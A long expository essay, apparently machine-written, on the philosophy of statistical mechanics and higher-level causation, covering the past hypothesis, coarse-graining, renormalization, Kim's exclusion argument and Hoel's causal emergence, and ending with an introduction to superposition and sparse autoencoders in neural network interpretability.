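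Roberts (2023) argues in *Does thermodynamics have a reversibility problem?* that it does not, because the asymmetry in thermodynamics belongs to processes that do not conserve energy in the mechanical sense, and the mechanics of such processes is asymmetric too. This is true of a sliding block slowed by friction. But friction transfers energy to molecules, and the mechanics of all the molecules together is conservative and reversible, so the problem returns when physicists describe the block and the table in full.

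The second law survives the two objections only as a statistical law. If an isolated system's entropy is far below its maximum, the entropy will very probably be no lower at a later time. Boltzmann tried to explain this by counting the molecular arrangements that correspond to each macroscopic state.

### Counting the ways to share energy

Six molecules can share six equal units of energy in 462 ways. Every molecule has one unit in only one of these arrangements, and one molecule has all the energy in six of them. In the most common pattern, which can occur in 120 ways, three molecules have no energy and the others have one, two and three units. If all 462 arrangements are equally likely, then on average 2.7 molecules have no energy, 1.6 have one unit, 0.9 have two and 0.5 have three, with the number continuing to fall at higher energies.

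For a large number of molecules, the commonest pattern is

nᵢ = α exp(−Eᵢ/kT),

where nᵢ is the number of molecules in a given cell, Eᵢ is the energy of a molecule there, and α is fixed by the total number. This is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, and Boltzmann identified it with equilibrium. Each cell here is a small range of positions and velocities. Boltzmann first tried dividing up the energy, as in the example of six molecules, and found that this gives the wrong distribution for a gas. He got the right one only with equal cells of position and velocity. Mechanics gives some reason to prefer these cells, because the laws of motion preserve volumes measured in this way, but it does not require anyone to use cells at all.

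The counting also assumes that the molecules do not affect one another's energy, so it works for thin gases but not for liquids or solids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), a more basic gap is that the argument leaves out motion. It would give the same "equilibrium" for molecules that never moved, even though they would never reach it.

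Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a simple model that adds movement. A box holds 100 numbered molecules, 70 of them in the left half. At each step, a number is drawn at random and that molecule moves to the other side. The first draw has a 70 per cent chance of reducing the number on the left to 69, and a 30 per cent chance of raising it to 71. After 100 draws, the expected number on the left is about 53. The split tends to even out because the fuller side has more molecules that can leave it, not because any force pushes them towards an even split.

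The draws in this model are random, whereas molecules obey definite laws. Boltzmann's explanation therefore works only if real molecules pass through their microstates much as if these were drawn at random. Some mechanical systems do not behave this way. For example, if the molecules bounced straight back and forth along parallel lines without meeting, their speeds would never change.

### Why the past needs its own assumption

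Suppose the Ehrenfests' model has been running for a very long time and there are now 70 molecules on the left. The chance that the next count will be 69 is 70 per cent but, awkwardly, so is the chance that the previous count was 69. A count of 70 is therefore about five times as likely to be a brief peak between two lower counts as a dip between two higher ones.

The same problem affects a real gas. If every microstate that fits the present macrostate is equally likely, then a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water will very probably be smaller in five minutes, and was very probably smaller five minutes ago. The prediction is right, but the conclusion about the past is absurd. The statistical assumption gives the same result for past and future because the laws it is combined with are symmetric in time.

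The usual remedy is to assume that entropy was low at the start. If the start of an experiment is the moment when someone dropped the ice into the glass, the same reasoning still implies that this arrangement arose by chance from a state of higher entropy. The American philosopher David Albert proposed in 2000 to place the start at the beginning of the universe, which had no earlier state. His first assumption, which philosophers call the past hypothesis, is that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. His second is that every microstate fitting that macrostate was equally likely. At any later time, the only microstates that count are those that fit the macrostate at that time and could have developed from the first one.

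Albert's proposal gives the right past. It also gives the right future only if the few microstates that lead to lower entropy are scattered evenly among the rest. Otherwise, excluding the microstates with false histories could leave too many that lead to lower entropy. Frigg notes that Albert finds the even scattering plausible but offers no proof.

John Earman argued in 2006 that the hypothesis is "not even false", because the entropy of the early universe has no well-defined value in general relativity. Eric Winsberg objected that low entropy in the universe as a whole is compatible with almost anything happening in one small part of it, such as a flask of gas.

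Some philosophers therefore apply the low-entropy assumption to individual laboratory systems. On a view inspired by Hans Reichenbach, a glass of iced water becomes a separate system when someone puts the ice in, and its low-entropy start belongs to that moment. Albert called this "sheer madness", partly because the microstate of the glass follows from the earlier microstate of the freezer, the water and the person's hand, so nobody is free to make a new assumption about it. Frigg thinks the strength of this objection depends on whether the laws of mechanics apply to everything at all times. Working physicists rarely consider that question. *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) observes that they usually derive equations for one-way processes without using the entropy of the early universe. A local assumption is enough to calculate how the ice melts, but it doesn't explain why the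 world contains freezers and other things so far from equilibrium.

### Boltzmann's entropy and Gibbs's

Physicists use two definitions of entropy for a changing system, and only one of them rises by itself. Boltzmann's is the familiar k ln W. It belongs to a single gas, and it rises when the gas moves into a macrostate with more microstates. Gibbs's belongs to a probability distribution ρ over all possible microstates:

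S = −k ∫ ρ ln ρ.

This entropy has the same form as Shannon's measure of uncertainty. It differs from the entropy that Dunkel and Hilbert defended, which is also named after Gibbs but is based on the count of microstates at or below a given energy.

The two definitions give nearly the same value in equilibrium but can differ greatly away from it. When a mole of thin gas expands freely to twice its volume, its measured entropy rises by 5.8 joules per kelvin. But if the probabilities follow the laws of motion exactly, the Gibbs entropy does not change, as Shalizi assumed in the objection about ice cubes. Those laws move and stretch the distribution like an incompressible fluid, changing its shape but not the volume it fills in phase space. The corresponding quantity in quantum mechanics also stays constant.

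Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, conclude that Boltzmann's definition is the one that matches thermodynamic entropy. They argue that a classical gas has a definite microstate but no probability distribution, so anyone using a distribution ρ must first decide whether it describes an observer's beliefs, the results of repeating an experiment, or something else. Wallace (2024), in *What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says*, instead defends the Gibbsian approach as the approach of mainstream physicists, who assign probabilities to a system and calculate how these change.

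The choice between Boltzmann's and Gibbs's entropy matters less for the second law than it seems. Boltzmann's entropy rises only because he groups microstates into macrostates, and Gibbs's can also rise if physicists ignore some of the detail in the probability distribution ρ.

### Gibbs's drop of ink

Gibbs compared the distribution to a drop of ink in a glass of water. If the glass is divided into 10,000 small cells, the drop might at first fill 100 of them. Stirring draws the ink out into threads so fine that every cell contains a little, but the total volume of ink and the exact entropy, k ln 100, stay the same. Replacing the contents of each cell by their average spreads the ink evenly over all 10,000 cells and raises the entropy by 4.6k, to k ln 10,000.

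This averaging is a form of coarse-graining, which the philosopher of physics Michael Redhead called one of the most "deceitful" devices in theoretical physics, because the rise in entropy appears to come from discarding information and not from the ink's motion. The usual defence is that no instrument can resolve the threads of ink, but then the one-way flow of heat would depend on how precise our instruments are.

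Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, defends coarse-graining without this appeal to ignorance. She works with a general method that the physicist Robert Zwanzig developed. It divides the probability distribution into a relevant part R, which physicists want to follow, and an irrelevant part I. For a thin gas, R might describe how single molecules are distributed, and I the correlations between them. Without any approximation, the laws of motion give an equation of the form

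dR/dt = F·I(0) + ∫ G(s) R(t − s) ds.

F and G depend on the forces between the molecules, and the integral runs over the time since the start. The rate at which R changes therefore depends on the irrelevant part at the beginning and on the whole history of R. This equation is still reversible. To get a one-way equation, physicists make two assumptions:

1. There was no irrelevant part at the start, so I(0) = 0.
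2. G fades to almost nothing before R has changed much, so the history no longer matters.

The remaining equation is dR/dt ≈ D·R(t), where D is a fixed operation. Under this equation, the entropy of R never falls. Diffusion in gases and radioactive decay both follow equations of this kind.

Robertson's main claim is that a coarse-graining is justified if it leads to an autonomous equation, meaning one in which the information it keeps, R, depends only on itself. Most ways of discarding information fail this test. Someone could reduce the positions of all the people in Cambridge to their centre of mass, but could not predict how that point will move without going back to the individuals. Robertson argues that the limits of our instruments are neither sufficient nor necessary to justify a coarse-graining. A grouping that matches what we can observe may have no autonomous equation, and physicists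 derive these equations without considering the resolution of their instruments. Finding a justified coarse-graining is then a discovery about the system, which partly answers the complaint that observers can coarse-grain as they please.

She also denies that repeated averaging creates the asymmetry. Where the method works, physicists can follow the exact distribution, average only once at the end, and find the same increase in entropy. The method fails for Hahn's spins because the correlations it discards later bring the spins back into step.

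### How much the derivation assumes

Robertson calls the result a "reduction-in-practice" and says the one-way behaviour is weakly emergent. She admits that physicists insert the direction of time rather than derive it. The same procedure, applied backwards in time, gives an equation in which entropy was higher in the past, and physicists reject that equation because it is false.

Te Vrugt and colleagues take this admission to mean that thermodynamics has not been reduced. Mechanics supplies the exact equation, but neither of the two assumptions that make it irreversible. The first is a condition on how the system began. They say physicists normally accept the second because they already know that one-way equations work. Te Vrugt and colleagues argue that brilliant physicists locked in a room with only the laws of quantum mechanics might predict that solids exist, but would presumably never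 guess that heat flows only one way. They propose adding the minus first law to the fundamental laws and using it to justify both assumptions. A related paper, *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021), is more favorable to Robertson's view and notes that physicists already choose their coarse-grainings by her criterion.

Mechanics can in principle settle one of the two assumptions, that G fades quickly, because this depends on the forces in a particular system. Mathematicians have proved a comparable result for thin gases of hard spheres. In 1975 Oscar Lanford showed that Boltzmann's one-way equation follows from the collisions, but only for a period shorter than the typical time between a molecule's collisions. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma extended the proof to much longer times in 2024. Both proofs assume that the molecules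 start out almost uncorrelated. For liquids and most other systems, te Vrugt and colleagues are right that the justification is still missing.

Any proof of this kind needs a condition on the initial state, because reversible laws treat both directions of time alike. But it is unclear why needing such a condition should count against reduction. Physicists say that Newton's laws explain the earth's orbit, even though those laws do not imply that the earth is 150 million kilometres from the sun. The condition also concerns microstates and their correlations, not heat. Te Vrugt and colleagues consider taking the past hypothesis as fundamental instead of thermodynamics, but prefer the minus first law, partly because it applies directly to each isolated system. Strictly, however, that law is false for a classical gas in a box, which will leave equilibrium given enough time. A low-entropy initial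 state is compatible with mechanics and allows for such exceptions.

The second law therefore does not follow from mechanics alone, but for some systems a statistical version of it follows from mechanics combined with a special initial state and a rule for assigning probabilities to microstates.

### Boiling with a finite number of molecules

When water boils at ordinary pressure, its volume increases about 1,600 times at a single temperature. Thermodynamics represents such a change by a sharp corner in the free energy, a quantity from which the density and other properties can be calculated. Statistical mechanics obtains the free energy from the possible energies of the whole sample:

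F = −kT ln Z, where Z = Σ exp(−Eᵢ/kT).

Each term in Z varies smoothly with temperature, and for a finite number of molecules the sum does too. A sharp corner appears only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of molecules goes to infinity while the density stays fixed.

Te Vrugt and colleagues quote Callender's summary of the difficulty as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Real systems have a finite number of particles.
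2. Real systems have phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when Z gives rise to a sharp corner or jump of this kind.
4. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions, through Z.

Some writers, including the chemist Ilya Prigogine, have given up the fourth claim and concluded that phase transitions do not reduce to the behaviour of molecules. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that the infinite limit is indispensable. He calls it "singular" because the behaviour at infinity differs in kind from that of any finite system, however large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with relativity at low speeds, where the answers get steadily closer to those of Newton's mechanics and nothing new appears at the limit.

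Callender gives up the third claim instead, and the British philosopher Jeremy Butterfield defends a similar position in detail. He holds that the behaviour we call a phase transition already appears in large finite systems, before the limit is reached. Suppose a toy magnet has N spins locked together so that they all point up or all point down. In a weak magnetic field, their average alignment is tanh(Nx), where x is the energy of one spin in the field divided by kT. At x = 0.001, 100 spins are 10 per cent aligned with the field, 1,000 are 76 per cent aligned, and 10,000 are aligned almost perfectly. With 10²⁰ spins, reversing a field 10¹⁵ times weaker than this would turn the magnet over completely. The curve is smooth for every finite N, but no experiment could distinguish the curve for 10²⁰ spins from a jump.

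Butterfield is more convincing on this point, since a kettle contains a finite number of molecules and the theory has to describe the kettle. Norton adds that if phase transitions really required infinitely many particles, every boiling kettle would refute the atomic theory. But giving up the third claim leaves no exact definition of a phase transition. Te Vrugt and colleagues suggest one from the mathematics of bifurcations, in which a steady state becomes unstable when a quantity such as temperature passes a certain value. They cite Uwe Thiele and colleagues, who studied two liquids that separate on cooling. Thiele's group used an equation for the concentration, with no molecules in it, and found a definite bifurcation in samples of finite size. So thermodynamics, at least in an extended form, can be corrected for the size of a sample without using a molecular description.

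### One step of renormalization

Above a certain temperature and pressure, the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears. For water this critical point is at 374 °C. As the temperature T rises towards the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between the liquid and the vapour shrinks in proportion to

(T_c − T)^β.

Measurements on several fluids, including xenon and carbon dioxide, put the critical exponent β between about 0.32 and 0.33. Some magnets lose their magnetization in the same way when heated, with an exponent of about 0.33. This agreement is an example of universality, and it needs explaining because water molecules and the spins in a crystal have very little in common.

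The explanation uses renormalization, which Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed for this purpose in the 1960s and 1970s. Take a large three-dimensional grid of spins that point up or down, in which neighbours tend to agree. One step goes as follows:

1. Divide the grid into cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 spins.
2. Replace each cube by a single spin that points the way most of its 27 spins do. A cube with 15 up and 12 down becomes one spin up.
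3. Shrink the new grid so that its spins are as close together as the old ones were.
4. Find the temperature at which an ordinary grid would look like the new one.

In a magnet slightly below its critical temperature, a small majority of spins point one way. The majority is larger among the cubes, so the new grid looks colder. A magnet slightly above the critical temperature looks hotter after the step, because averaging hides its small patches of aligned spins. At exactly the critical temperature there are patches of every size, and after enough steps the grid reaches a fixed point, where further steps leave it looking the same.

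Near the fixed point, each step multiplies a small distance from the critical temperature by about 5.72 and the magnetization by about 1.767. If the magnetization is proportional to (T_c − T)^β, then 5.72^β must equal 1.767, which gives an exponent of β ≈ 0.326. The best current calculations give 0.3264, in good agreement with the measurements.

A fluid can be treated in nearly the same way by dividing it into small cells and calling each one "up" if it is dense and "down" if it is not. Its forces differ from those in a magnet, but averaging weakens the effects of these differences, and even the most persistent effect shrinks by about 60 per cent at each step. The fluid and the magnet therefore approach the same fixed point. Averaging does not remove differences in the number of dimensions or in the symmetry of whatever becomes ordered. In magnets whose spins can point in any direction, β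 is about 0.37, and in a flat layer of up-and-down spins it is exactly 1/8.

### Two readings of universality

Batterman takes universality as evidence against reduction. Deriving the exponent separately from the molecules of water and the atoms of a magnet would give the right value for each, but would not explain why the values agree. They agree because both systems approach the same fixed point, and a true fixed point exists only for an infinite system, since a finite grid runs out of spins. In his view, universality is therefore a case of multiple realization that no description of particular molecules can explain.

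His opponents, among them Alexander Franklin and Patricia Palacios, answer that finite systems are enough, and a simple calculation supports them. A crystal of 10²¹ atoms has about ten million along each edge, which allows 14 steps before only a few blocks are left. If the most persistent differences shrink by 60 per cent at each step, about three millionths of their effect remains. Two real samples should therefore agree very closely, though not perfectly, and nobody has measured β nearly well enough to detect the difference. The calculation also supports the reductionist reply to Laughlin and Pines, because it explains at the atomic level why most of the details make no difference.

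Norton thinks that the two sides are often comparing different levels. Thermodynamics reduces, approximately, to the statistical description of very many particles, but that description does not reduce to the behaviour of a few particles taken separately. Earlier theories followed one spin, replaced all the others by their average effect, and predicted β = 0.5. They failed because departures from the average control what happens near a critical point. Anderson's claim that more is different is correct here, but it concerns the step from few particles to many, both of which the lower-level theory describes.

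Thermodynamics alone also cannot predict the correct exponent. The equation that Thiele and colleagues used for finite samples implies that the difference in concentration shrinks as the square root of T_c − T, again an exponent of 0.5. Close to the critical point, this value is wrong for both liquids that separate on cooling and boiling liquids. A thermodynamic equation can include the correct exponent if someone measures it first. To predict 0.326 without a measurement, physicists had to start from a model of many interacting parts, although almost any model with the right symmetry and number of dimensions would have given the same value.

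## Whether temperature is a cause in its own right

Suppose someone throws a sealed can of compressed air into a bonfire. The air inside starts at 300 K and five atmospheres, and the seam splits at ten. Because the volume and the number of molecules stay the same, the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature, and the can bursts when the air reaches 600 K. Most people would say that the rise in temperature made it burst. But molecules striking the metal pushed the seam apart, and someone who could follow every one of them would predict the burst without mentioning temperature. Philosophers disagree about whether the temperature caused anything or only the molecules did.

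### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument that the lower level does all the work, although his own subject was the mind. His opponents hold that a pain depends on events in the nervous system without being identical to them, and that both cause a person to wince. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls Kim's argument the leading objection to this view. For the can, it has five premises:

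1. **Supervenience:** the temperature of the air cannot differ without some difference in its molecules or their surroundings.
2. **Distinctness:** temperature is not the same property as any molecular property.
3. **Closure:** if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a sufficient microphysical cause at that time. For the burst, this is the microstate of the air and the can.
4. **Exclusion:** no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is overdetermined, as when bullets from two guns reach a victim's heart together.
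5. **No overdetermination:** bursting cans are not like that.

It follows that the temperature did not cause the burst.

Kim did not think the argument implies that only particle physics describes causes. In 1998 he pointed out that it compares two properties of the same thing, such as a person's pain and the state of their nerves, rather than a thing with its parts. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its parts can. Similarly, no single molecule can burst a can. The alternative cause to temperature is also a property of the air as a whole, namely that it consists of molecules moving in a certain way.

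Kim also gave up distinctness for any property that scientists can define by its causal role and then trace to whatever plays that role. Temperature is such a property. Mean kinetic energy plays the role in a simple gas, so the gas's temperature is not a second cause competing with the molecules. By 2005 Kim thought that the qualities of conscious experience were the main properties that could not be treated this way. In *Does the Supervenience Argument Generalize?*, Bliss and Fernandez (2011) find three readings of the claim that Kim's argument, if it works for psychology, works for every special science. Only some of these readings are plausible, and Bliss and Fernandez blame the confusion on picturing the world as a stack of levels with physics at the bottom.

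Kim was closer to Fodor than this dispute suggests. Loewer notes that both thought that microphysical things make up everything the special sciences study and that the laws of microphysics are complete in their own domain. Only Fodor also thought that the special sciences have causal relations that do not reduce to those of physics.

Identifying temperature with mean kinetic energy does not quite settle the case of the can. Mean kinetic energy is a summary of the microstate, so someone could repeat the exclusion argument with the exact microstate as the sufficient cause and the mean energy as redundant. But the exclusion premise is doubtful here. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim as writing in 1991 that two independent sufficient causes would overdetermine an event, "which seems absurd". The two bullets are independent because either could have missed. The air's mean energy and its microstate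 are not independent in this way, because nobody could remove the mean energy and leave the microstate as it was.

### No more specific than necessary

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet color is enough to make the pigeon peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo concluded that the redness has the better claim to be the cause, because a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to make the difference and no more specific. Putnam had made a similar point about explanation with his example of the square peg.

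List and Menzies (2008) used this idea against Kim in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. They treat a cause as something that makes a difference, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and would not occur without it. A temperature of at least 600 K passes both tests, because the can would have held if the air had stayed cooler. The exact microstate passes only the first, because if the molecules had not been in exactly that arrangement, they would almost certainly have been in another one at the same temperature, and the can would have burst anyway. List and Menzies infer that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others. In a case like the can, the lower-level property does not qualify as a cause.

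The same tests show that temperature is not always the right cause to cite. A temperature of exactly 612 K is too specific, since 605 K would have been enough. Someone with a pump could also burst the can at 300 K by doubling the amount of air in it, so "a pressure of at least ten atmospheres" covers more cases than "a temperature of at least 600 K". The temperature made the difference in the bonfire only because the amount of air and the volume stayed the same. But pressure is also a large-scale quantity, so preferring it to temperature doesn't support citing the exact microstate as the cause.

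Kim could answer that a cause has to produce its effect, and that knowing what would have happened otherwise doesn't show that temperature pushes on anything. If that is what "cause" means, he is right about the can, since the push comes from the molecules. In that case, the two sides partly mean different things by "cause". To prevent the next burst, an engineer needs to know what would have made a difference.

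On James Woodward's interventionist account, one variable causes another if changing the first by an intervention would change the second. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that this account puts too few limits on the choice of variables to favour higher-level explanations. For example, a variable could have only two values, one exact microstate of the air in a can at 600 K and one at 300 K. Switching between them changes whether the can bursts, so by Woodward's test an exact microstate does as well as the temperature.

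Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reformulated proportionality in reply to such criticisms. Roughly, he prefers variables that give more information about when the effect would and would not occur. A variable whose only values are two microstates gives no information about what happens at 450 K or 700 K, so temperature is the better variable. But a variable with a value for every possible microstate would give all the information that temperature does. Woodward needs another condition to explain why anyone may ignore this more detailed variable.

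### When the molecules stop mattering

Woodward, in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, considers an effect that depends on many lower-level variables. An investigator may replace them with a few upper-level variables if, once an intervention has set the upper-level values, any further lower-level changes consistent with those values would not change the effect. The lower-level details are then conditionally irrelevant, though they can still matter in other ways. Woodward notes, for example, that the standard equations of fluid flow would fail if the forces that hold molecules together were different enough. He requires only that the upper-level theory be correct to an acceptable approximation.

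To test this on the can, we rearrange the molecules while keeping the temperature at 600 K and the volume and number of molecules the same. Suppose the can holds a third of a litre, or about 4 × 10²² molecules, and the seam responds to the average force on a square millimetre over a millionth of a second. About 2 × 10¹⁶ molecules strike that patch in that time. Chance differences in their number and speed change the force by about eight parts in a billion. If the fire is heating the air by one degree a second, these differences shift the burst by about five millionths of a second either way. The exact microstate therefore does not affect whether the can bursts, or the time of the burst to the nearest thousandth of a second. It may still determine the exact microsecond, or which point on the seam splits first.

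A very few microstates are exceptions to the rule. Suppose all the molecules move parallel to the length of the can, half in each direction. Their mean kinetic energy is the same as before, but the pressure on the two ends is three times the usual value because all the motion is along one axis. The can would burst even though the kinetic temperature is still 300 K. Such arrangements are a negligible share of the total, and air in one of them is not in equilibrium, so it has no thermodynamic temperature. Woodward's condition therefore holds, to an excellent approximation, for air in equilibrium. An investigator chooses which effect to ask about and how exact the answer must be, but whether the condition is met depends on the air and the can.

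### Measuring causes in bits

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel went further than Woodward and tried to measure how strong causal relationships are at each level. In 2013, he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that a higher-level description can score better than a lower-level one on a measure called effective information. They called this causal emergence. To calculate effective information, an experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and works out how many bits the chosen state gives about the next one.

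*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) applies it to a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the system moves to each of those seven with probability 1/7. If it is in the eighth, it always stays there.

1. If the experimenter starts the system in each state 1/8 of the time, it is also in each state 1/8 of the time after one step. Identifying the next state without knowing the first one therefore takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
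2. If the starting state is one of the first seven, there are still seven equally likely outcomes, which leaves log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of uncertainty. This happens 7/8 of the time. Starting in the eighth state leaves none, so the average is 2.46 bits.
3. The starting state therefore supplies 3 − 2.46, or about 0.54 bits.

We can group the first seven states into a macrostate A and call the eighth B. Each macrostate always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, the choice gives one bit of information about the next macrostate. By this measure, the two-state description is nearly twice as informative as the complete one.

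Hoel compares the grouping to an error-correcting code. A sender who chose among all eight states would find most messages garbled, but one who chose only between "one of the first seven" and "the eighth" could send one bit per step without errors.

A gas seems to fit this pattern well because its molecules shuffle constantly while its temperature stays the same, but an isolated classical gas does not shuffle at random as the eight-state system does. Each of its microstates leads to exactly one later microstate, and no two lead to the same one, so effective information at the lowest level is as high as it can be. For the air in the can, it would be about 10²⁴ bits, far more than any thermometer reading supplies. This counts against the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), which calls statistical mechanics a typical theory of causal emergence and concludes that the laws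 of thermodynamics have a stronger causal effect than the dynamics of molecules.

Hoel accepted in 2016 that causal emergence is impossible in a system like this, but left open whether real physical systems are like it. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) adds that only a model of the whole universe could be free of outside disturbance. The can in the bonfire is disturbed by the fire and the surrounding air. But if the randomness comes from leaving these out of the model, the higher level's advantage reflects what the model omits.

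### Which interventions to count

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that Hoel compared two different experiments, and he calls the result a "normalization issue". If each of the eight states is chosen equally often, A occurs seven times as often as B, but in the calculation for the macrostates A and B occur equally often. Aaronson uses a variant in which the first seven states all lead to state 1, which gives the same 0.54 bits and 1 bit. If both descriptions use the same mixture of starting states, knowing the microstate always gives at least as much information as knowing the macrostate, because the microstate determines the macrostate.

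The original eight-state system shows how much depends on the mixture. The last column of the table gives the information as a fraction of the maximum possible for that number of states, which is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two.

| Description | How often the experimenter chooses the eighth state | Information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight states | 1/8 of the time | 0.54 bits | 0.18 |
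| Two macrostates | 1/8 of the time | 0.54 bits | 0.54 |
| Eight states | 1/2 of the time | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| Two macrostates | 1/2 of the time | 1 bit | 1 |

The two descriptions give exactly the same information when the starting states are mixed in the same proportions. The increase from 0.54 bits to 1 bit comes entirely from choosing the eighth state more often.

Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replied that matching the mixtures has absurd results. To measure the causal link between a light switch and a bulb, an experimenter would have to count the atomic arrangements that correspond to "up" and "down", although in practice people try both positions equally often. Hoel is right about how people test switches, and his reply justifies using equal weights to study one level, but it doesn't show that a difference between scores from two experiments is a difference in causal strength.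 He conceded that a better measure of causation might not show the effect.

Effective information can also favour the wrong groups. In another of Hoel's examples, the first seven states behave differently. State 1 never leads to state 7, while state 4 leads there two times in seven. Grouping all seven raises the score from 0.81 bits to 1 bit but hides this difference, which would matter to anyone interested in state 7. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports this sort of criticism and notes that later versions also require macrostates to predict microstates to a set accuracy.

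Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines gave a medical example of the same problem in 2004. Total cholesterol combines two kinds that affect the heart differently, so the result of raising it depends on which kind goes up. Temperature largely avoids this problem, since nearly every way of bringing the air in the can to 600 K has the same result. Woodward's condition distinguishes these cases directly, whereas a high effective information score does not.

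### Hoel's revision and what it measures

Hoel has since replaced the measure. In *Now published* he admits that the original theory had flaws, particularly in effective information. His 2025 version starts from two features of a causal relationship, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect when something else happens instead of the cause. He also uses entropy-based versions of these, and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. For the eight-state system with equal weights, the score rises from 0.18 to 1 when the first seven states are grouped together.

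The revised theory also no longer picks a single level. Hoel's earlier theory reversed Kim's argument, because the macroscale could exclude the microscale. Now each scale is credited with what it adds to the score of the scales below it. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended this to every possible way of grouping a system's states. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Most groupings lower the score. In a six-state example, the full description scores 0.63, a poorly chosen grouping 0.13, and a grouping into suitable pairs 0.84.

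Hoel says that the gains no longer depend on equal weights, and the table confirms this. If the experimenter chooses the eighth state 1/8 of the time at both levels, the score still rises from 0.18 to 0.54. But the information is 0.54 bits at both levels. The score, in its entropy-based form, is the information divided by its maximum, so it rises because the two-state description has a lower maximum. A high score means that a description wastes few of its distinctions, which is useful to know when choosing variables, but it does not measure how much causal power the description has. In 2016 Hoel praised effective information for giving a light switch 1 bit and a dial with 256 settings 8 bits, since the dial controls more, but the new measure gives both a score of 1.

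Using sufficiency and necessity directly doesn't avoid the difficulty. State 3 leads to state 5 with probability 1/7, while A leads to A with certainty, but A covers any of the first seven states, so it is a vaguer effect than state 5 and easier to bring about. If the effect is the same for both, such as ending up anywhere but the eighth state, starting in state 3 is just as sufficient as starting in A. They differ only in necessity, because starting in state 5 would have had the same result. Likewise, the can's microstate and its temperature are both sufficient for the burst, but only the temperature comes close to being necessary. Hoel makes this point himself about a thermostat that reads 20 °C, and it is very nearly what List and Menzies say about difference-making.

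*Consilience in Causation* (2025), which Hoel co-wrote, examined a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics and other fields, and found cases in which each measure is higher at the macroscale. Causal emergence is therefore not a quirk of one formula. But when the microscopic dynamics contain no uncertainty, as in the isolated gas, the measures are usually higher at the microscale.

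The philosopher Joe Dewhurst thinks that Hoel has found a good way to choose descriptions rather than new causal powers. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), he points out that nobody can change a macrostate without changing the microstate beneath it, so every higher-level process comes with a lower-level one. He connects Hoel's measure with Dennett's real patterns and regards the emergence as a matter of explanation and prediction. Aaronson sees nothing in higher-level causes that should trouble a reductionist. He is happy to say both that he scratched his nose because it itched and that his nose consists of particles whose behaviour follows from physical laws.

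Dewhurst's reading fits the example of the can better than the idea that temperature has extra causal power. Someone who could set the position and velocity of every molecule could raise the temperature, but could also do things that controlling the temperature doesn't allow, such as keeping the can whole at 600 K by turning the molecules away from the seam. If causal power means what someone could bring about, the lower level has more of it. Temperature is still the right explanation for why the can burst, because almost any other arrangement of the molecules at 600 K would have burst it too.

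## Whether to explain AI systems from their parts or from their overall activity

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Training sets the weights, which determine how strongly each neuron affects others. Each input produces its own activations, the numbers that the neurons put out. Nobody can follow every molecule in a can of air, but the AI company Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. However, the numbers have no labels, and nothing in the file shows which ones represent Texas or lying. Physicists knew the temperature of a gas long before they could observe its molecules, whereas researchers have a network's complete microstate and are still looking for the right large-scale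 quantities.

Some researchers start from the parts of an AI system and work up to the whole, while others start from a concept they care about and look for it in the activity of the whole network.

### More features than neurons

In the bottom-up programme, usually called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find the parts of a network that carry out a task and work out how those parts interact. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

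The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across many neurons. A feature is a property of the input or the task that the network represents internally, such as "this text is about Texas". *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example with three neurons, in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

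In a larger network, the activations of 1,000 neurons define a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. Only 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 3 per cent. If k other features are active at the same strength, they add an error to the reading of any one feature of about √(k/1000) of its size. Ten other active features cause an error of 10 per cent, and a thousand cause an error as large as the feature itself. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible because few sentences are about, for example, both Texas and chocolate.

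A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. It approximates the activations x as a sum of directions,

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M,

where each d is a direction of fixed length, each a is how active that direction is (never below zero), and M is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Training minimizes

(error in x)² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_M).

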